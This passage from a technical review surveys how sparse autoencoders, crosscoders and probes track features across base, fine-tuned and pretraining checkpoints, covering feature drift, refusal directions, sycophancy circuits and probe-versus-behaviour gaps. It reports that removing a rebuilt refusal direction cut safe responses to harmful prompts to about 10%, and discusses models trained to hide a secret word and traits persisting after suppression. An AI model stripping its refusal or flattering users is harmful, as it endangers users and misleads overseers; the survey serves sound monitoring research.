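SAEs trained on the base model transferred to the chat model for Mistral and Qwen but failed completely for Gemma, whose weights had changed more than usual between the two versions. For Qwen, the base SAE gave a lower loss than the chat SAE but explained much less variance, so the two measures of reconstruction can disagree.

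These figures exclude tokens with extremely large activations, such as the marker that opens a text, which make up fewer than 1% of all tokens. With those tokens included, the base SAE explained only 32% of the variance in Mistral's chat model. Kissane and colleagues raised this to 65% by training the base SAE further on 5 million tokens from the chat model, compared with 800 million for a new SAE.

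Kissane and colleagues tested only reconstruction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* also tested whether features fire similarly in two fine-tuned models and their base models. In a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, the features' strengths had a mean correlation of 0.958 with those in the base model. In a Gemma v1 2B model fine-tuned on Python code, the mean correlation was 0.39, and the base model's SAE reconstructed activations far worse than predicting the average activation would. About 10% of the sampled Gemma features still had correlations above 0.8, though this could be noise, according to the post. Another possibility is that some of these features respond to single words, which are easy to recognise in any checkpoint.

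Later studies relied on this kind of transfer. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) used SAEs trained on base models to find features in two chat models. Changing the strength of those features changed how often the chat models refused. This supports using the features to control refusal, but it does not establish that they have the same meaning in the base models.

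### Feature drift in six models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison that covered two sizes each of Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, from 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained an SAE at each of three depths in each base model, using 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active at a time.

To separate the effect of new text from that of a new model, they applied these SAEs to the base model reading web text, the base model reading chat conversations, and the chat model reading the same conversations. Switching to conversations raised the unexplained variance by about 5 percentage points, and switching to the chat model added 2 to 3 more, so most of the increase came from the change of text. Both increases were very small for the Qwen models, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained many conversations.

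Kissane and colleagues had attributed transfer to the similarity of the two models' activations. Galichin and colleagues tested this explanation on tokens where the activations differed substantially, with a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13–17% of tokens, depending on depth. For each one they computed

$$\text{ER}=\frac{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-\hat x_{\text{chat}}\rVert^2}{\lVert x_{\text{chat}}-x_{\text{base}}\rVert^2},\qquad \text{IR}=\frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|},$$

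where $F$ is the set of features that fired. ER was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the old SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activation than the base activation was. Similarity between the models therefore cannot be the whole explanation. IR was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active features in each model, this means that between 18 and 67 of them were the same.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, which they call feature drift, and seldom creates new ones. As a case study, they took the refusal direction of the Gemma-2-2B chat model and tried to rebuild it from the base model's SAE features. They ranked features by how much more strongly they fired on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, once in the chat model and once in the base model. They then found the combination of the top features that came closest to the refusal direction:

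| Number of features | Cosine, features chosen in base model | Cosine, features chosen in chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 features were on both lists. Removing the direction rebuilt from the 64 chat-selected features lowered the share of safe responses to harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the real refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless prompts. Removing the direction rebuilt from the base-selected features left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused refusals less than 5% of the time.

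### Whether fine-tuning reuses features or creates them

The refusal result is weaker evidence for reuse than it looks. If the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations well, the refusal direction, being a mean difference, is approximately

$$r\approx W_{\text{dec}}\,(\bar z_{\text{harmful}}-\bar z_{\text{harmless}}),$$

where $\bar z$ is the average strength of each feature in the chat model. The chat-selected features are the largest positive terms in this sum, so they should rebuild the direction better than the base-selected features whether or not fine-tuning reused anything. The prompts also differed, because the chat model read its official chat format and the base model read a plain template. As with the direct comparisons of refusal directions discussed earlier, the format may account for some of the difference.

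A low reconstruction error also does not rule out new concepts, because a large dictionary can approximate a direction unrelated to its features. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the 64 closest of 65,536 random directions can be combined into a vector with a cosine of about 0.5 to any target. An old dictionary could therefore reconstruct a truly new direction as an unusual combination of old features. Galichin and colleagues chose features by firing instead of closeness, and chance would then give a cosine of only about 0.12, so their features do carry information about refusal. A new concept that appears in few texts would also add very little to the unexplained variance.

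The overlap between active features may also be low because a small change in an activation can change which SAE features are active. Suppose two features point 20 degrees apart and the SAE keeps only the stronger one. If an activation between them turns from 8 to 12 degrees away from the first feature, the active feature changes and the overlap falls from 1 to 0, although the cosine between the two activations is 0.998. With TopK, features ranked near the cutoff can swap in the same way. Galichin and colleagues do not report the overlap for activations that differ by the same amount within a single model, so we cannot tell how much of the change is specific to fine-tuning.

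*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) has the same gap. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and compared raw activations with the feature strengths from a fixed SAE. After training on a language-inference task, the layer 22 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, but the feature strengths had only 0.557. Chopra interprets this as a large change that doesn't show up in the raw activations.

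A simpler explanation is that the raw cosine includes a large component common to all text. Suppose this component makes up 91% of an activation's squared length and does not change, while the remaining 9% has a cosine of 0.557 with its old value. The raw cosine is then

$$0.91+0.09\times0.557\approx0.96 .$$

The same calculation with a remainder of 7–11% reproduces the layer-22 results for the three larger fine-tuning datasets. It assumes that the SAE's strengths change about as much as the remainder does. A researcher could check this assumption by subtracting the average activation before computing the raw cosine.

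A few large feature shifts can lower the cosine a lot, so a low cosine does not mean that most features changed. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics mainly shifted a small subset of SAE features.

The best evidence for reuse comes from features that researchers found in a base model and then followed through fine-tuning. Galichin and colleagues cite two examples from 2025. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful data amplified "misaligned persona" features in base models, and Ward and colleagues found that training on reasoning amplified a direction for backtracking, in which a model reconsiders an earlier step. These cases show that fine-tuning can reuse features, but not how often it does. To establish reuse for refusal, researchers would need to identify what the 64 chat-selected features respond to in the base model and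 check that they still respond to it in the chat model.

### How crosscoders compare checkpoints

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two or more models at once. Every feature has a single strength $f_j$ for each token but a separate direction in each model:

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}}=\sum_j f_j\,d_j^{\text{chat}}+b^{\text{chat}} .$$

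If a model has no use for a feature, the feature's direction in that model should shrink to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, measure this with the relative decoder norm,

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

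They class a feature as chat-only if $\Delta_j$ is above 0.9, base-only if below 0.1, and shared if between 0.4 and 0.6.

The measure depends on activation size. If all activations double between two checkpoints, an otherwise unchanged feature gets a value of 0.75 and no longer counts as shared. Researchers should therefore first scale the activations of both checkpoints to the same average norm. The measure also ignores direction. A feature with equally long but perpendicular directions in the two models still counts as shared, even though the old direction would be useless for steering the new model.

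### False new features and their corrections

The first crosscoders used an L1 penalty,

$$\sum_j f_j\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big),$$

and Minder and colleagues found that it produces false chat-only features in two ways.

In a crosscoder, complete shrinkage can make a feature that both models share look as if fine-tuning had created it. Suppose a feature contributes 1.5 to the chat activations and 0.5 to the base activations whenever it fires. For a contribution of true size $a$, the fitted size $c$ minimises $(a-c)^2+\lambda c$, which gives $c=a-\lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda=1$, the fitted contributions are 1.0 and 0. The feature's $\Delta$ should be 0.83, but the fitted contributions give 1, the value for a feature found only in the chat model.

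The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. The L1 penalty is the same whether the crosscoder uses one shared feature or a base-only and a chat-only feature that fire on the same tokens, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions.

To detect both problems, they ask how well a supposedly chat-only feature explains the base model's activations. The best multiplier is

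$$\beta_j^{\text{base}}=\frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\;d_j^{\text{chat}}\cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert^2\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2},$$

and they divide it by the same quantity for the chat model. A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally present in both. Computing the ratio on the crosscoder's reconstruction errors reveals shrinkage, and computing it on the reconstructions reveals decoupling.

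In Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 chat-only features of an L1 crosscoder failed these checks. Minder and colleagues then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts. Most of its chat-only features passed the checks. BatchTopK discourages decoupling because two separate features take two of the limited number of places among those it keeps.

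They also tested whether the features matter for behaviour by adding them to base activations and running the chat model's upper layers on the result. Near the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's predictions, and the other half closed 6%. With L1, the higher-$\Delta$ half did no better than the other half. Over whole responses, even the full BatchTopK crosscoder missed much of the difference, and its reconstruction errors contained at least as much information about chat behaviour as its features did.

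One chat-only feature fires when a user states something false, which makes it relevant to sycophancy. But 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's. Base models have seldom seen these markers, so some of these features may reflect unfamiliar formatting more than a new trait.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates on new inputs. The problem arises because both models share a single strength $f_j$ for each feature. Suppose a base model represents apology only when the text contains an apology, and the chat model uses the same direction on harmful requests too. On those requests, the feature would need to be active in the chat model and inactive in the base model, which a shared strength does not allow. The crosscoder can instead add a chat-only feature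 that points along the apology direction. What Galichin and colleagues call drift would then look like the creation of a new feature. Comparing the directions of chat-only features with those of shared features could reveal some of these cases.

Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, argue that narrow fine-tuning changes activations too little and too rarely to compete with common shared features for the limited places, even with BatchTopK. They reserve 80% of the features for differences and add a second loss,

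$$\mathcal L_\Delta=\big\lVert (h^{\text{ft}}-h^{\text{base}})-(W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}})\,z_\Delta\big\rVert^2,$$

where $z_\Delta$ contains only the reserved features. In ten fine-tuned models, among them one trained on false facts and one trained to hide a secret word, this method found features that steered the new behaviour. It outperformed other SAE-based methods but only matched simpler ones that analyse activation differences without a dictionary.

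*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves separate features for each model, and *SAE on activation differences* trains an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations. All three approaches assume there are differences to find. A useful control would be to train the same crosscoder on two checkpoints between which little changed and count the "exclusive" features it reports.

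### Features followed through pretraining

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders on sets of two or three pretraining checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. To find features that matter for subject–verb agreement, they estimated how much setting each feature to zero would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They then divided each of these effects by the feature's total across checkpoints. For example, the shares for a Pythia feature for plural nouns that denote people were 0.02 after 1 billion tokens, 0.68 after 4 billion and 0.30 after 286 billion.

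Features in early checkpoints often responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to grammatical classes, such as prepositions. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some language-specific features were replaced by features shared across languages. The important features kept changing after accuracy on agreement had levelled off, so a steady benchmark score does not mean that the features behind it are stable.

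A feature's importance could fall and then recover. A feature for the fragment "man" scored 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at the three Pythia checkpoints, so comparing only the first and last would have missed the dip. But the L1-type penalty that Bayazit and colleagues used can shrink a feature's direction to zero at one checkpoint, which leaves the feature with no measured effect there. Some of the apparent disappearances may therefore be artifacts of the penalty.

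In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained a separate SAE at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They matched features between successive checkpoints by correlating their activation strengths on 20,000 tokens. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation and rejected pairs correlated below 0.5. In the 160M model, 51 features persisted through at least four of the six checkpoints after initialization, and 37 of these were present by step 1,000 of 143,000.

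At step 1,000, the features' firing patterns already resembled their final patterns, but their output directions were almost unrelated to the final directions. Stecher and colleagues replaced the final directions of the 51 features with those from step 1,000. This raised the prediction loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features (0.90). An early feature can therefore fire on much the same content as a late one and still be useless as a steering vector.

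They did not fit an alignment map, so a rotation of the whole residual stream could explain this result. The output matrix was also still changing at step 1,000, which is 0.7% of the way through Pythia's pretraining. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that this matrix reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through.

The 51 features may also provide little evidence about character traits. Nearly all of their effect on the loss came from 19 features that researchers could barely interpret, many of which responded to broken text characters and other fragments. Removing the 32 more interpretable features had no measurable effect.

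Matching also fails to separate changes in the model from differences between SAEs. Citing work by Paulo and Belrose, He and colleagues warn that SAEs trained with different random seeds learn partly different features. Suppose 60% of features match between two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. If matches are independent, only 13% of features would survive four matches in a row, even if the model never changed. Stecher and colleagues found that the number of persistent features varied by at most 12% across seeds, but this does not show whether the same features persisted.

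He et al. avoid having to match features across checkpoints by fitting one dictionary to 32 checkpoints, although they apply it to the output matrix, not to activations. A feature can become inactive at some checkpoints and still keep its identity. They also replace the L1 penalty with one that levels off for large contributions, so it does not keep shrinking features that are clearly in use.

### Choosing a dictionary

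| Option | Likely false change | Change it may miss | Work for each new checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| One old SAE | Similar features swap places | A new concept that old features can approximate | Run the texts through the model |
| A new SAE each time, with matching | The SAE's random seed changes its features | A rotation, if firing stays the same | Train and match an SAE |
| One crosscoder | Shrinkage, decoupling or norm growth | A rare or small change | Retrain on all checkpoints |

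An old SAE is the natural first choice for tracking a feature that already has a name. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) used one with 256 features at every fine-tuning checkpoint and measured how much each feature's strength changed on 115 neutral prompts. Such scores can show when something changes, but the developer still needs to check on labelled texts that a "flattery" feature separates flattering replies from merely polite ones. For a single trait, a frozen probe may serve the same purpose with less work.

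Fine-tuning the old SAE, as Kissane and colleagues did, restores reconstruction with little compute and keeps the feature numbering. They did not check whether each numbered feature still had the same meaning.

Crosscoders are more useful for finding changes nobody anticipated. Bayazit and colleagues needed roughly 6 hours on one A100 GPU to train a crosscoder on two checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, and 12 hours for three, so training one on many checkpoints of a large model would take a lot of compute.

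Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint makes the fewest assumptions about what the checkpoints have in common, but some features can fail to match even between SAEs trained on the same checkpoint. To measure this, the developer can train two SAEs with different seeds on one checkpoint and match their features before matching across checkpoints. If 60% of features match between seeds and 45% match between checkpoints, the developer can estimate that roughly 75% of the features persisted (0.45/0.60). Without the comparison between seeds, the developer would conclude that more than half had disappeared.

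## Stable representations with changed behaviour

If a probe works as well on a new checkpoint as on the old one, that is good evidence that the model still encodes the property in the same way. But the rest of the model may use the property differently, because training can change the later computation without changing the encoding.

Take the earlier two-dimensional example, in which the two classes lie 4 apart along the first axis with a spread of 1. Suppose the later layers turn an activation $h$ into an answer score $r\cdot h$, where the vector $r$ stands for the combined effect of their weights. The answers then separate the classes by

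$$d'_{\text{answer}}=\frac{r\cdot\Delta\mu}{\lVert r\rVert}=4\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $r$ and the class difference $\Delta\mu$. With $r=(1,0)$, the answers are as good as the best probe. If training turns $r$ to (0, 1), they fall to chance, and if it turns $r$ to (−1, 0), the model ranks almost every pair the wrong way round. The activations are identical in all three cases, so frozen probes, refitted probes and cosines between re-extracted directions would all show no change.

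### Judging who wrote a text

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, measured both encoding and use in six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. The models read German texts and had to say whether a human or an AI wrote each one. A model's score for a text was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". Laubrock converted the AUROC of these scores to $d'$, the separation of the two classes in units of their spread. $d'$ is 0 at chance. It is negative when human texts tend to get higher "AI" scores than AI texts do, which a badly placed threshold cannot cause because AUROC does not depend on one.

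| Texts | Probes, median $d'$ | Base models' answers, mean $d'$ | Post-trained models' answers, mean $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| 103 newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| 238 textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The models' answers reflected little of the information the probes could decode, and post-training lowered the answers' $d'$ by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). For a model that starts at chance, a fall of 0.34 takes the AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.405. The decline appeared in 14 of 18 combinations of model and text type, but held across all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings in only 8. It would be hard to notice in conversation, because in 23 of 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

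Post-training also changed how the models used other information in the prompt. Laubrock told the models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. An ideal judge would raise its log-odds by $\ln 16\approx2.77$ when the stated share rose from 20% to 80%. The base models shifted by 0.18 to 1.40, and five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93. The post-trained models gave more extreme scores in general, which explains part of the increase. A probe for authorship would not have revealed any of the increase.

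Probes carried between the base and post-trained checkpoints lost at most 0.15 of $d'$ on average when applied to activations at the tokens of the text. This is a weak test for the newspaper and textbook texts, because most of those probes had the highest $d'$ the data allowed. On the chat messages, where a loss would have been easier to detect, no model lost more than 0.16.

The result was different at the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. There the transferred probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. In four of the six families, even probes trained on the post-trained model did worse on some texts than the base model's probes had. This supports the earlier explanation for why fine-tuning degraded Duan's last-token probes more than probes that averaged over many tokens. A developer comparing two checkpoints can therefore find either a stable representation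 or a changed one, depending on which token the probe reads.

### Where the change sits

For Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, most of the decline on the textbook summaries came with SFT. Laubrock located the decline within the network by stitching the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other. This needed no connecting map because both checkpoints come from the same pretrained weights. In a second test, Laubrock ran one checkpoint and replaced its activations at chosen tokens with the other's, at layer 16 of 32.

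| Model answering about textbook summaries | Apertus, $d'$ | OLMo 2, $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Lower layers from base, the rest from SFT | 0.59 (8 layers) | −0.01 (16 layers) |
| Lower layers from SFT, the rest from base | −0.50 (8 layers) | −0.48 (6 layers) |
| SFT, with base activations at the question | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Base, with SFT activations at the question | −0.42 | −0.61 |

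Swapping the activations at the text had almost no effect at this depth. The difference was in the activations at the question that follows the text, although the weights responsible were in the early layers. This is possible because the early layers process every token, so they also help compute the question's activations, which later take in information from the text.

There are exceptions in the lower half of the network. In Apertus, swapping the text activations at single layers up to layer 12 moved the answers by roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference between the checkpoints, even though probes at the text transferred well. The same swaps had no effect at any layer in OLMo 2. The stitched models also sometimes behaved oddly. For example, the Apertus hybrid with eight SFT layers did much worse than the SFT model. Stitching therefore identifies weights that can carry the difference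 between checkpoints, but doesn't establish where the model computes it.

### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in all six families, both before and after post-training. But the base models' answers had a $d'$ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. After SFT, $d'$ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the maximum for this test, for Apertus. The two Gemma 3 models improved similarly, though their base versions rarely gave either of the expected answers. The base models of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already answered well, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse after post-training.

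Laubrock also trained truth probes on unnegated statements and applied them to negated ones. In the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probes tended to score false negated statements above true ones ($d'$ of −1.28 and −1.43), as if they detected only whether the city and country belong together. Probes trained the same way after SFT had a $d'$ of +0.69 and +3.05. A researcher who re-extracts a "truth direction" from simple statements at each checkpoint may therefore be tracking a different property each time.

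Part of the repair was a change in the representation itself. Replacing the OLMo 2 base model's layer 12 activations for the statement alone with those from the SFT model produced 82% of the improvement. SFT had changed how this model encodes a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new encoding. In the other three models tested, the same swap produced at most 19% to 45% of the improvement.

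Post-training may damage one judgment and repair another because of the examples in the SFT data. OLMo 2's SFT data contained 2,685 requests to judge whether statements were true or false, but a keyword search found none to judge authorship. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. The $d'$ of its answers rose to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but fell to −0.58 on the chat messages, where the signs of AI writing differ from those in news. Probes at the text barely changed, while those at the last token were disturbed. Fine-tuning on random labels also disturbed the last-token probes, even though it gave answers close to chance on the newspaper and textbook texts, so the amount of drift at the last token is a poor guide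 to how behaviour has changed.

The study leaves the original decline unexplained, because fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce it. Authorship is also easy to encode, since a classifier using only word frequencies matched the probes. A character trait may behave differently.

### Sycophantic answers and carried digits

*Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) gives more direct evidence on how changes in the use of a representation relate to sycophancy. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is B, and counted how often a model abandoned a correct answer for the suggested one. In three models, resetting eight attention heads to their output without the cue reversed 69–92% of these switches, compared with at most 8% for random heads. Copying the base model's query and output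 weights for such heads into the assistant barely changed its behaviour, so alignment training had not caused the switching by changing those weights.

Most of the base models already followed cues in plain text. In chat format they seldom answered correctly even without a cue, so there were few correct answers for a cue to change. Fine-tuning one of them on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none with a cue, raised its cue-following in chat format to the level of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Comparing the models only in chat format would have suggested that post-training created the cue-following.

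The final reinforcement-learning stage then strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. In six middle layers, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between the checkpoints from before and after this stage. These patterns set how much each token draws on earlier ones. When the cue was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect 61–73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. Attention patterns depend on the activations, so this result does not rule out some change in encoding. The heads played only a modest role in sycophancy in free-form answers.

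In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) found that probes read the carried digits in addition problems about equally well in Olmo 3 7B after SFT and after reinforcement learning, even though the model's reasoning changed. The final model's written working led to more correct answers than the earlier checkpoints' working did, no matter which checkpoint was given it.

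Steering with the probe directions failed to change a carry correctly. A more flexible method, which learns which part of an activation to swap between two problems, produced exactly the predicted answer in 1 of 64 cases after SFT and 8 of 64 in the final model. The interventions may have targeted the wrong places, but nobody has yet shown that either checkpoint adds by using the carry that the probe reads.

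### Fast suppression and slow drift

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how long an encoding can outlast the behaviour it supported. They used an artificial language whose rules they knew completely. Each sequence starts as one symbol, which expands into two lower-level symbols, and the expansion repeats through four levels to produce 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They trained a small transformer on this language, then fine-tuned it on sequences that used only three of the six.

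The model soon stopped writing the deleted expansions. To see whether it still understood them, the researchers replaced a permitted expansion in the context with a deleted one of the same meaning and compared the resulting activations,

$$q=\frac1d\,\mathbb E\big[\hat h(x)\cdot\hat h(x')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two versions of the sequence and $\hat h$ is the activation with each of its $d$ coordinates standardised. A value near 1 means that the model treats the two expansions as synonyms. It stayed near 1 long after the deleted expansions had vanished from the output, and fell only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

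Luo and colleagues attribute the two speeds to different kinds of movement in the weights. The optimiser Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. If the training data push a weight steadily in one direction, it moves $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, but if the pushes are random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt t$. Travelling a distance $D$ therefore takes

$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\Big(\frac{D}{\eta}\Big)^2 .$$

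Tripling the learning rate should make suppression three times faster and make the representation disappear nine times faster. Runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values could preserve the representation without preventing the suppression. Strong weight decay made the representation disappear sooner.

The same order of events appeared in a 34-million-parameter model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model had almost stopped writing French long before step 100, and its representation of French sentences deteriorated only afterwards. In code models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between the two changes appeared only in limited cases. All of these experiments narrowed the training data and none used reinforcement learning, so the timing could be quite different in a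 full post-training run.

If the pattern holds there, a frozen probe's score could stay stable long after the model has stopped showing the behaviour. When the score does drop, the cause may be random drift rather than a new change in behaviour. A researcher who used the probe to date the behavioural change would place it far too late.

### Side effects of steering

A steering vector can also continue to affect outputs but in a different way. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in the fine-tuned ones. Aggregate scores hid this difference. The researchers hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates activations along fewer directions and so entangles unrelated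 behaviours.

*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) offers the related explanation that different behaviours share parts of the activation space, so steering one also changes others. Under either explanation, the size of a steering effect is not enough to show that a vector still does the same thing at a later checkpoint. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) separates efficacy, whether steering changes the target property, from specificity, whether it changes only that property. *SteeringControl* (2025) likewise scores both the target behaviour and behaviours that steering was not meant to change. Most of the transfer studies described earlier report only the target trait, so they could miss a loss of specificity.

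### Measuring values at successive checkpoints

Suppose a frozen probe distinguishes false user claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.95 at two checkpoints, but the first model corrects 80% of the false claims and the second only 40%. The unchanged AUROC makes it unlikely that the second model has lost the ability to recognise false claims, which suggests that the change is in what it does after recognising them. A developer who had used only the probe would have concluded that nothing had changed.

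The behavioural test should use the same items as the probe, so the developer can check whether the two agree on each item. Laubrock did this with a probe for AI-written news, fitted on the base model and applied to the chat messages. The probe's scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct news labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Laubrock could therefore identify which encoded property the answers had begun to follow. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method for finding changes nobody thought to test, which compares outputs before and after an intervention and controls the rate of false discoveries.

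Behaviour alone can be just as misleading about a model's representations. The Apertus base model's answers did not distinguish true negated statements from false ones, although a probe separated them perfectly. Two models can also behave similarly but have different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) trained pairs of networks with different training histories for a further 50,000 shared updates. Both versions ended with about 98.4% accuracy and disagreed on only 2.9% of predictions, but the measured difference between their representations had not shrunk.

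For a developer who has trained a model not to flatter, the most worrying case is that flattery has disappeared from the output but the trait remains in the model. Luo and colleagues found that their bilingual model recovered French immediately if they put it back into the training data before the representation had deteriorated, but relearned it much more slowly after that. The developer could run a similar check by briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model on a few flattering replies, then comparing how quickly it starts flattering again with how quickly a model that never flattered learns to do so.
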